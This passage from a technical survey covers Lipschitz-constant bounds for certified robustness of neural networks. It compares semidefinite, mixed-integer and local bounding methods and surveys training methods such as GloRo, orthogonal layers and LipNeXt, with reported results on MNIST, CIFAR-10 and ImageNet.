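The large matrix makes LipSDP slow. For n hidden layers of m units, the solving time grows like n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16. Because the matrix links each layer only to its neighbours, *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) can replace the single large problem with a small one per layer.

ECLipsE works forward from the input. At each layer, it chooses a weighted length for changes in that layer's outputs so that the weighted length of a change never grows from one layer to the next. At the input, this is the ordinary Euclidean length, so the weighted length of the change in the last hidden layer is at most the Euclidean length of the change in the input. Combining this with the output matrix gives a bound on the change in the scores. Unlike a spectral norm, which measures only how much a layer can stretch a change, the weights also capture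 the directions in which it stretches.

The split doesn't loosen the bound, because the small conditions all hold exactly when the large one does. ECLipsE can still be slightly looser than LipSDP, because it fixes each layer's multipliers using only the next layer's weights. Its running time grows like nm⁴. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, so it needs no solver and its running time grows like nm³.

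Xu and Sivaranjani tested both on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. Here the radius that the layer product would certify counts as 1:

| Layers and units per layer | LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 80 | 1.31 in 303 s | 1.31 in 28 s | 1.14 in 0.05 s |
| 50 layers of 20 | 2.64 in 83 s | 2.62 in 17 s | 1.61 in 0.006 s |
| 50 layers of 80 | over 15 min | 1.49 in 82 s | 1.21 in 0.09 s |
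| 100 layers of 80 | over 15 min | 1.79 in 157 s | 1.33 in 0.14 s |

The method is much faster than LipSDP and almost as tight, but its improvement over the layer product is modest and shrinks as the layers get wider. With 50 layers of 1,000 units, ECLipsE-Fast finished in 16 seconds but improved the radius by only 10%. ECLipsE itself exceeded the 30-minute limit at 300 units per layer. The experiments include no exact constants for these networks, so they do not measure how loose the bounds still are.

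The same tests included LipDiff, another method for scaling semidefinite bounds to larger networks. On one 50-layer network, its bound was 2.6 million times larger than the layer product. A certifier that runs such a method should also compute the layer product and keep the smaller bound.

### What ignoring the biases costs

LipSDP and ECLipsE use the weights and the activation's slope range but not the biases, so their bounds must hold for every choice of biases. The exact Lipschitz constant of ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) is 1, because both units switch on at x = 0. Changing the second unit to ReLU(2x − 2) raises the constant to 3, because only the first unit is on between x = 0 and x = 1. LipSDP gives 3 for both networks because their weights are the same.

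For the ten blocks that leave x unchanged, LipSDP is no better than the layer product. If every unit in those blocks had a bias of 1, each block would compute ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals 2x near zero, and the ten blocks together would have a slope of 1,024 there. A bound that ignores biases, as LipSDP's does, must also hold for this biased network, so it is at least 1,024, although the exact constant without biases is 1.

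*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) separates this loss from the loss in the semidefinite program. It defines the formal constant as the greatest gradient length when each unit's slope can take any value in its range, independently of the others. The exact constant is never larger, and it may be smaller because some combinations of slopes may not occur at any input. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, the paper proves that LipSDP's Euclidean bound exceeds the formal constant by at most 25%, and that the bound from its own program for l-infinity distances, GeoLIP, exceeds it by at most 78%. A better semidefinite program could therefore tighten the bound only a little on such networks, and any looseness beyond these limits must come from ignoring the biases.

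On some networks, ignoring the biases does not loosen the bound. Wang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 16 hidden units and computed the formal l-infinity constant for one class score by trying every combination of active units, which gave 175.24. The steepest gradient among 200,000 random inputs was also 175.24, so the formal constant was exact. GeoLIP gave 185.18, which is 6% too large, and the layer product gave 578.54.

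GeoLIP's advantage over the layer product was much larger with eight layers. It took 5.5 minutes to compute a bound of 8,327, while the layer product gave 82 million, so GeoLIP's certified l-infinity radius would be about 9,900 times larger. The steepest sampled gradient was 1,131, so GeoLIP's bound was at most 7.4 times the true Lipschitz constant. The layer product is especially loose in this norm because it adds the absolute values of the weights in each row, which removes cancellation between positive and negative weights.

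Kuang and colleagues cite an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that wraps an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program to reduce some of these losses.

### Rescaling the units first

Semidefinite programs give tighter bounds than the layer product partly because they correct for poorly scaled units. Rescaling ReLU units can change the layer product without changing the network's function, but LipSDP with one multiplier per unit gives the same bound for every such scaling.

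Kuang and colleagues tested how much one could gain from the scaling alone. They trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, then used a standard optimiser to find the scaling of the 200 units that minimised the layer product:

| Bound | Constant | Time | Relative certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 26.78 | – | 1 |
| Layer product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s | 1.22 |
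| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s | 1.50 |

Certifying a prediction at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, in this network's input units, requires a margin of 11.4 with the original product, 9.3 after rescaling and 7.6 with ECLipsE.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that rescaling achieves more than half of the semidefinite program's tightening in about a tenth of the time. This holds for the Lipschitz constant, where rescaling achieves 54% of the semidefinite program's reduction. For the certified radius, rescaling achieves slightly less than half of the gain, 22% compared with the semidefinite program's 50%. They add that the gap between the two methods nearly disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

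Every scaling gives a valid bound, so a certifier can stop the search at any time. This makes rescaling a sensible first step before solving a semidefinite program.

### Exact constants for small networks

An exact method has to work out which combinations of active units can occur, so it must use the biases. Jordan and Dimakis do this in LipMIP by encoding the network's forward and backward passes for a mixed-integer solver. The forward pass determines which units are active, and the backward pass computes the gradient.

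The difficult step in the backward pass is multiplying a number g by a unit's on/off variable z, because the solver accepts only linear conditions. If g always lies between known limits l and u, four inequalities force the result h to equal g · z:

- l · z ≤ h ≤ u · z
- g − u(1 − z) ≤ h ≤ g − l(1 − z)

The first line gives h = 0 when z = 0, and the second gives h = g when z = 1. If we let z take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP. It is much quicker to solve, but it gives an upper bound on the constant rather than its exact value.

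Solvers close the gap between the two by branch and bound. They pick an undecided unit, treat the "on" and "off" cases separately, and compute an upper bound for each. They discard any case whose upper bound is below a gradient length already found elsewhere. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but a solver can stop early and still return a valid, though looser, bound, because the largest upper bound among the remaining cases is always valid.

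LipMIP's exact values allow a direct comparison of the faster methods. For the networks that distinguish 1s from 7s, the region was an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an image. The other networks had ten inputs and 70 hidden units, and the region was the whole unit cube. The table gives the quotient of margin and bound as a share of its value with the exact constant:

| Method | Digits | Time | Ten inputs | Time |
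|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 100% | 69 s | 100% | 39 s |
| LipLP | 72% | 0.2 s | 22% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | 61% | 0.002 s | 20% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | 47% | 21 s | 72% | 2.7 s |
| Layer product | 32% | under 0.001 s | 9% | under 0.001 s |

LipSDP is at a disadvantage on the digits because it bounds the global Euclidean constant, while the comparison is with a local l-infinity constant. Converting between the norms loosens the bound more when the network has more inputs.

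Jordan and Dimakis also tested SeqLip, which Scaman and Virmaux proposed in 2018 along with their hardness proof. SeqLip takes neighbouring layers in pairs and searches for the combination of active units that best aligns them. The search is greedy, improving one choice at a time, so it can miss that combination. On these networks, SeqLip's estimates averaged about twice the exact constant, but they are not guaranteed to be upper bounds, so they cannot support a certificate.

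Other exact methods include LipBaB (2021), which applies branch and bound directly to the Lipschitz constant, and its 2026 successor ExLipBaB, which handles piecewise linear networks in general. The hardness results apply to all of these methods. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that computing exact Euclidean constants is intractable even for the simplest input-convex networks without biases. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect exact values to be computable for networks with millions of parameters, and see LipMIP mainly as a way to measure the accuracy of faster methods.

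### Constants that hold only near one input

If a Lipschitz constant is valid only within distance R of the input, the radius it certifies is at most R or the margin divided by the constant, whichever is smaller, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem.

Suppose the margin is 1, and a certifier has computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of the score difference for three regions:

| R | Constant within R | Margin divided by constant | Certified radius |
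|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best of these certificates is 0.2, four times the radius from the largest region.

Combining the first two rows certifies a slightly larger radius of 0.26. The margin can fall by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 over the first 0.1 of distance, and by at most 5 per unit of distance after that. The remaining 0.8 therefore covers at least another 0.8 / 5 = 0.16.

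Measuring certified accuracy at a fixed radius ε requires only one region per input. The certifier sets R = ε and checks whether the margin exceeds ε times the Lipschitz constant.

### How local bounds loosen as the region grows

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* presents Fast-Lip, which computes a local Lipschitz bound. Fast-Lip first finds the range of possible inputs to each unit over the region being certified. If the range is entirely positive, the unit's slope is 1; if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0; otherwise, the slope could be either. Fast-Lip then works backwards through the network with these slopes to find a range for each entry of the gradient.

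For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) around x = 1, both units stay on as long as R is below 1, so the method finds the exact constant of 1. For R = 1.5, the region includes negative inputs, so both units are undecided. They then contribute slopes of 0 to 3 and −2 to 0, and the bound rises to 3, although the exact constant is still 1. In a network with thousands of units, a larger region leaves more of them undecided, and the errors compound from layer to layer.

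Kuang and colleagues note that such bounds become uninformative on large regions, but that the Lipschitz constant is easy to compute accurately on small enough ones. The LipMIP comparison fits this pattern: Fast-Lip's bound was 63% too large on small balls around digits and 388% too large on the unit cube, though the two measurements also used different networks.

Unlike most of the other methods, Fast-Lip has published certified radii, but in the attack comparison they were sometimes smaller than those from the global layer product. Later methods propagate more information. RecurJac (2019) bounds the entries of the Jacobian by analysing the activations of several layers together. Shi and colleagues (2022) bound local l-infinity constants and can add branch and bound when the first bound is too loose.

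Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, replaced the separate ranges with zonotopes. A zonotope describes several quantities as sums of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If u and v both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, separate ranges allow u − v to be anything from −2 to 2. A zonotope keeps track of the shared x, so it gives exactly 0. Their tool, ZLip, therefore introduces errors only at the nonlinear steps, while Fast-Lip also introduces them at the linear ones.

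They compared ZLip with Fast-Lip on variational autoencoders, which turn short codes into images, using an l-infinity ball of radius 0.05 around the code of an MNIST digit as the region. Fast-Lip's average bound was 9 times ZLip's for the smallest network, 440 times for the medium one and 8,700 times for the largest. The paper gives 46,746 for the largest, probably because it averages the ratios for individual inputs. ZLip took 1.4 seconds per region, compared with 0.004 seconds for Fast-Lip. These networks do not classify inputs, so they have no margin to divide by the Lipschitz constant and no certified radius.

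On small classifiers with two inputs and 100 units per layer, ZLip gave the tightest proven bounds for up to eight hidden layers. At nine layers, LipSDP's bounds were tighter, but it was about a thousand times slower. Using ZLip's ranges as the limits l and u in LipMIP made the exact computation up to 100 times faster.

### Local semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite programs can use local information too. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine the layer-by-layer method with a separate slope range for each unit:

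1. At each layer, compute a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to each unit's input.
2. Multiply it by R to find how far the unit's input can move from its value at the centre of the region.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation over that range.
4. Use these slopes in the layer's small semidefinite program, and continue to the next layer.

For example, a tanh unit whose input stays between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42, compared with 0 to 1 over all inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never make the bound larger. For very small regions, their bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, and no valid bound can be smaller than that norm. As R grows, the slope ranges widen and the advantage over a global bound disappears.

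The paper's formula for tanh is unsafe if taken literally. It takes the slope at whichever end of the range is closer to zero as the largest slope. For a range from −1 to 2 this gives 0.42, but the slope at 0 is 1. The same formula appears in the ZLip paper. Both papers also correctly state the general rule, which is to use the largest slope anywhere in the range, so a certifier should follow that rule instead.

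ECLipsE-Gen-Local still takes time proportional to the depth, and one version needs no solver. But any local method has to repeat its work for each input and each radius of interest. At 1.4 seconds per region, one pass over the 10,000 MNIST test images takes almost four hours. Computing ECLipsE's global bound for the MNIST network took less than five minutes, and a certifier can use that bound for every image.

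## Training networks so that the cheap bound is nearly exact

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the layer-product bound small, but if the training loss includes the bound, gradient descent can move towards weights that make it tight. A certifier then only has to compute one norm per layer, once, without solving a semidefinite or mixed-integer program.

### Counting uncertified inputs as errors

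Leino and colleagues build the certificate into the training loss using the additional output described earlier, which equals the highest score a rival class could reach within distance ε. They call the result a GloRo ("globally robust") Net. The additional output is never the correct class, so the ordinary classification loss penalises every example that the network misclassifies or fails to certify.

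Suppose the correct class scores 5, the only other class that matters scores 3, ε is 0.5, and the bound on how fast the gap can close is 6. The additional output is then 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, which exceeds 5, so the example counts as an error even though the prediction is correct. If training lowers the bound to 3, the additional output falls to 4.5 and the example is certified.

Gradient descent can lower the bound by making the function flatter, which reduces L*. It can also keep the function almost unchanged and shift to weights with a smaller layer product, which reduces the looseness factor k. Kuang and colleagues credit this second effect for the tight bounds that Leino and colleagues observed.

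Tsuzuku and colleagues had already trained against a global bound in 2018, but their loss added the worst-case change to every score except the correct one. GloRo adds a single new score, set by the closest competing class, so it avoids penalising classes whose boundaries are far away. Huang and colleagues compared the two on one CIFAR-10 architecture with ReLU units. The older loss certified 38.1% of test images at radius 36/255, and GloRo certified 49.3%. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 6.9 seconds with GloRo, compared with 1.8 for ordinary training and 47.5 for BCP, a method that uses local information.

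### How tight the bound becomes

To test the bounds after training, Leino and colleagues used optimisation to search for the steepest slope they could find. This gives a lower estimate of L*, so dividing the upper bound by it gives the largest value that k could have:

| Network | Upper bound | Lower estimate | k is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 390 |
| MNIST, GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
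| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 12 million | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | 22 million | 360 | 61,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

The figures for the ordinary networks may overstate k, because the search could have missed steeper points. For the GloRo networks, neither the upper bound nor the lower estimate can be far from the exact constant. Leino and colleagues calculate that replacing the upper bound with the lower estimate would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The exact constant lies between the two, so computing it could add at most about six points.

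### Layers that preserve length

Some networks are built from 1-Lipschitz layers, so their Lipschitz constant is known in advance to be at most 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the layers 1-Lipschitz, but the product of the layer norms can still be a loose bound. Suppose one layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have norm 1, so the product is 1, but together they shrink every vector tenfold, so the exact constant is 0.1.

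Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity, and then

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖² for every vector v.

An orthogonal weight matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. It stretches every direction equally, so consecutive orthogonal layers cannot be misaligned, and the product of their norms equals the Lipschitz constant of the linear part of the network. Hu and colleagues note that some 1-Lipschitz layers are not orthogonal when training starts but become nearly orthogonal by the end.

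Brau and colleagues classify the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- **In the loss.** Parseval networks (2017) add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity. The weights end up close to orthogonal, but nothing guarantees a norm of exactly 1.
- **In the layer.** The network learns unconstrained numbers, and a formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix. In the 2-by-2 case, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and the result is a rotation by the angle a. Every value of a is allowed, so ordinary gradient descent works, but each training step has to compute the formula and its gradient.
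- **In the optimiser.** LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies them by a small rotation at each step. For small steps, the first few terms of the exponential series are accurate enough. The errors still accumulate, so at the end of each pass through the data the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. Hu and colleagues present a theorem that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. The theorem is missing a condition, because sliding the weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) around a row of three pixels also preserves length. It holds when the set of weights is at most half as wide as the image, which covers the usual 3-by-3 convolutions.

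LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. The shifts are essential for recognising spatial patterns. Without them, the network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because this lost information about position.

### Activations that preserve length

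ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards any change to a unit that is off. If a change of length 1 is spread evenly over a layer's units and half of them are off, the change that gets through has length 0.71. After ten such layers, its length is only 0.03. The bound of 1 is still valid, but the scores barely change with the input, which makes large margins hard to achieve.

MinMax, also called MaxMin, arranges the units in pairs and puts the larger value of each pair first, so (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1). Sorting only reorders values, so a small change to them keeps its full length unless it alters the order. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a GloRo network with MinMax certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 49.3% for one with ReLU. Its ordinary accuracy was also higher, at 77.0% compared with 70.7%.

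The absolute value also preserves length. It is closely related to MinMax, since the larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2. LipNeXt applies the absolute value to three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which improved certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by only half a percentage point over MinMax. A layer that uses ReLU can also preserve length if it adds its input back. For example, the simplest version of the convex potential layer (CPL) computes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

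In a network built only from orthogonal matrices and MinMax, the gradient of the difference between any two scores has length √2 at almost every input. The computed bound, the global Lipschitz constant and the local Lipschitz constant are therefore equal. The certified radius can then be smaller than the true radius only if the direction in which the score difference shrinks fastest changes on the way to the decision boundary.

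### One forward pass from input to certificate

A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to show the whole calculation. Take the input (1, 3).

1. The first layer has the orthogonal weight matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). It maps the input to (−1, 3).
2. MinMax sorts this into (3, −1).
3. The second layer has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). It gives the scores (2.6, 1.8), so the network predicts the first class with a margin of 0.8.
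4. All three steps have a constant of 1, so L̂ = 1 and the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or 0.566.

The nearest tie is at about (1.50, 2.73), where both scores are 2.2. It is also 0.566 away, so the certificate is exact here.

If GloRo trains this network with ε = 0.5, the additional output is 1.8 + √2 × 0.5 = 2.51. This is below the first class's score of 2.6, so the network certifies the example. If the first class is correct, the additional output raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.37 to 0.86, so training still pushes the two scores strongly apart. With ε = 0.6, the additional output would be 2.65 and the network would abstain.

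### Losses that enlarge the margin

Once the Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1, a larger certified radius requires a larger margin. Plain cross-entropy is poorly suited to setting the size of that margin. A margin of 0.2 is enough to certify a prediction at a radius of 36/255, but with two classes it corresponds to a probability of only 55%, so the loss is still as high as for any very uncertain prediction.

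Many training methods therefore modify the scores before computing the loss. They subtract an offset, typically √2 · L · ε, from the correct class's score, so that the loss is low only when that score exceeds the others by more than the offset. They also divide the scores by a temperature. At a low temperature, even a small margin makes the loss tiny, so training focuses on other examples, whereas a high temperature keeps enlarging the margins of examples that are already correct. According to Brau and colleagues, a high temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

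Later losses target training more selectively. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adapts the offset to whichever competing class is currently closest. BRONet's loss reduces the reward for margins that are already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other examples.

Fazlyab and colleagues reward the certified radius itself. Their method, CRM (certified radius maximisation), computes for each correctly classified example the radii r_j = (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj against all rivals j. The smallest of these is the certified radius, but it depends on one rival at a time, so they replace it with a smooth version:

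−(1/t) · log Σ exp(−t · r_j).

This never exceeds the smallest radius and is at most log(K − 1)/t below it for K classes. For example, with radii of 1 and 1.5 and t = 5, it gives 0.98.

CRM also uses a better bound than the layer product. ReLU(v) equals v/2 + |v|/2, so a network that multiplies by W, applies ReLU and multiplies by G is the sum of a linear part and a part with half the usual slope. Its constant is at most

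½ · ‖GW‖ + ½ · ‖G‖ · ‖W‖.

For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the new formula gives a bound of 3.05, compared with 5.10 from the layer product and 3 from the semidefinite program. The formula needs no solver, but the number of norms to compute grows with the square of the network's depth.

On MNIST, CRM certified 63.4% of test images at radius 1.58. With the layer product, the same network would have certified barely 1%, because training had tightened the new bound, which was in the loss, but left the layer product loose. Averaged over pairs of classes, the Lipschitz bound was 64 with the new method and 266 with the layer product.

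Fazlyab and colleagues report that CRM beats GloRo by about 7.5 points on MNIST, but they compare it only with the ReLU version of GloRo. Leino and colleagues had already reached 62.8% with the MinMax version. The gain on CIFAR-10 is clearer, where CRM certified 64.2% and GloRo 58.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo did better, certifying 22.4% compared with CRM's 18.0%.

### Choosing the constant

Multiplying the scores of a finished network by a constant does not change its certified radii, but the permitted constant matters during training because cross-entropy depends on the size of the scores. As Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out, dividing the scores by a temperature has the same effect as changing L. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different fixed values of L and no offset. The table gives percentages:

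| L | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

Relaxing the constraint steadily improves ordinary accuracy, but among these values certified accuracy peaks at L = 4. At L = 128, the network withstood AutoAttack on a third of the images at radius 0.5, yet the certificate covered almost none of them at 0.141. Either the attack missed many adversarial examples or the certificates were far too small. Training with a loose constraint does little to make a network's certificates useful, even when its layers have known constants.

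LiST sets L automatically by making the network's confidence match its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature T that would best correct the confidence on held-out images, and divides L by T. If the scores are twice as large as they should be, it halves L. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another.

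The Lipschitz constant that gives well-matched confidence does not certify the most images. With no offset, LiST settled at about L = 35 and certified 34.5% of images at radius 36/255, though an ablation in the same paper gives only 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. Adding an offset of 3 raised certified accuracy to 63.1% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9%.

### Are global bounds too restrictive?

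Huang and colleagues argue that training against a loose global bound regularises a network too heavily. Because this bound must hold even far from the data, training may flatten the function more than certification requires and lose accuracy. They instead train with a local bound, which ignores units whose output cannot change near the current input.

To make more units constant, they cap each ReLU at a learned maximum, so its output is constant above the cap as well as below zero. Another term in the loss encourages units to stay in these flat regions. The local bound can then leave out more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices. With GloRo's loss and ReLU units, the change raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.3% to 51.3% and ordinary accuracy from 70.7% to 76.4%. Their best MinMax network reached 60.7% certified and 77.4% ordinary accuracy, compared with 58.4%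 and 77.0% for GloRo, but the MinMax network also used a different loss.

Leino and colleagues had proved that a local bound cannot raise the best achievable certified accuracy on a given dataset. For two classes, let f be a single score whose sign decides the class, and let S be a finite set of inputs. Suppose that at every x in S,

|f(x)| > ε · K(x),

where K(x) is the local Lipschitz constant within ε of x. Then there is a function g that makes the same predictions on S and satisfies |g(x)| > ε · K_g at each of these points, where K_g is its global constant.

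The proof builds g directly:

1. Two certified inputs with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need two different classes.
2. Assign every possible input to the class of the nearest point in S. The boundary between the classes is then more than ε from every point in S.
3. Let g be the distance to this boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. A distance can't change faster than the input moves, so K_g is 1 and g certifies every point in S.

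If S contains the points 0 and 1, which have different classes, and ε is 0.4, then g(x) = x − 0.5 works. Its magnitude is 0.5 at both points, and its slope is 1 everywhere. Leino and colleagues extend the theorem to more than two classes.

The theorem does not cover inputs that f classifies correctly but can't certify, which are part of Huang and colleagues' complaint. For two classes, a similar construction handles them. Each certified point gets a target slightly above ε, and each of the other correctly classified points gets a target slightly above 0. Let g(z) be the largest value of "target minus distance to z" over all points of the positive class. This function is 1-Lipschitz, is at least the target at every positive point and, if the targets are close enough to ε and 0, is at most minus the target at every negative point. So in principle, using a global constant need not reduce certified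 or ordinary accuracy on a finite dataset.

But g depends on the points and labels in S, so matching a local method's results on a test set this way would require the test labels. The theorem does not show that g works on new inputs, that a network of a given size can represent it, or that gradient descent will find it. It also uses the exact Lipschitz constant of g, while a certifier has only an upper bound on it. Leino and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties of training and of loose bounds. The two positions are compatible, since a good globally Lipschitz function exists but training against a loose bound may miss it.

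Later results suggest that tightening the global bound helps at least as much as making it local. LipNeXt uses a global bound and certifies 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 without extra data, compared with the 60.7% from 2021. Part of that gain comes from a much larger network and better training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

### Penalising the product or building special layers

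Kuang and colleagues tested whether a penalty on the layer product can compete with layers that guarantee the Lipschitz constant by construction. They compared it with four such methods, all using ReLU. AOL rescales the columns of each weight matrix, CPL and its generalisation SLL add a layer's input back to its output, and Sandwich builds the condition from LipSDP into the weights.

Their own method leaves the weights unconstrained and adds μ times the layer product to the loss. It periodically multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ doubles if the bound is twice the target. They also replace ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos x and sin x. The squares of their slopes, −sin x and cos x, add up to 1 for every x, so the activation preserves the length of small changes.

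The table gives the training loss on MNIST at three of the ten target bounds:

| Method | Bound 10 | Bound 27.8 | Bound 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| AOL | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CPL | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SLL | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Layer product, ReLU | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
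| Layer product, cosine and sine | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

CPL had the lowest loss at the three smallest of the ten bounds, and the cosine and sine network had the lowest at the other seven. At the three largest bounds, even the ReLU network with a penalised layer product beat all four special designs.

These experiments measure training loss, not certified accuracy. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method. A rough conversion from loss to certified radius suggests that the small bounds matter most for certification. When one incorrect class has nearly all of the remaining probability, a small cross-entropy loss is about e^(−margin). CPL's loss at bound 10 corresponds to a margin of 8.1 and a certified radius of 0.57. The cosine and sine network's much lower loss at bound 100 corresponds to a margin of 18.6 but a radius of 0.13. At bound 10, that network's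 radius would be 0.53, slightly below CPL's.

The penalty did better at a tight bound on another task, compressing MNIST images to a few numbers and reconstructing them with a 1-Lipschitz network. With 32 numbers, the cosine and sine network's error was 23% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the four special designs beat principal component analysis in that test.

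### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best GloRo network certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255 in 2021. Hu and colleagues' January 2026 comparison shows how far Lipschitz networks have come since then. Some of the networks also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model. All accuracies are percentages:

| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
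|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

When the two networks are similar in size and trained without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. Making LipNeXt four times larger improves its ordinary accuracy but lowers its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images largely fixes it. But more data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each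 doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

ImageNet has long been the weak point of Lipschitz certification. LipNeXt's largest versions have one and two billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Generated images | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
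|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than the earlier network's, and its ordinary accuracy is more than twice as high. At radius 36/255, it leads BRONet by 3.6 points when BRONet is trained without generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet is trained with them. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers stopped helping at around 64.

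The certified changes are still small. A 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so a change of length 36/255 spread evenly alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Even at that radius, the two-billion-parameter network leaves almost 59% of the test images misclassified or uncertified.

LipNeXt also trains in bfloat16, a format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. If rounding leaves the matrices' norms slightly above 1, a certifier that assumes a constant of exactly 1 could report radii that are too large. Running Gram iteration on the finished weights would remove this particular error.

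## What an exact constant still misses, and certificates that use other information

Training can bring the computed bound close to the exact Lipschitz constant, but even the exact constant can certify a radius far smaller than the true one. The constant limits how fast the score gap can shrink, and the certificate applies that one limit in every direction and at every point, even where the gap shrinks slowly or grows.

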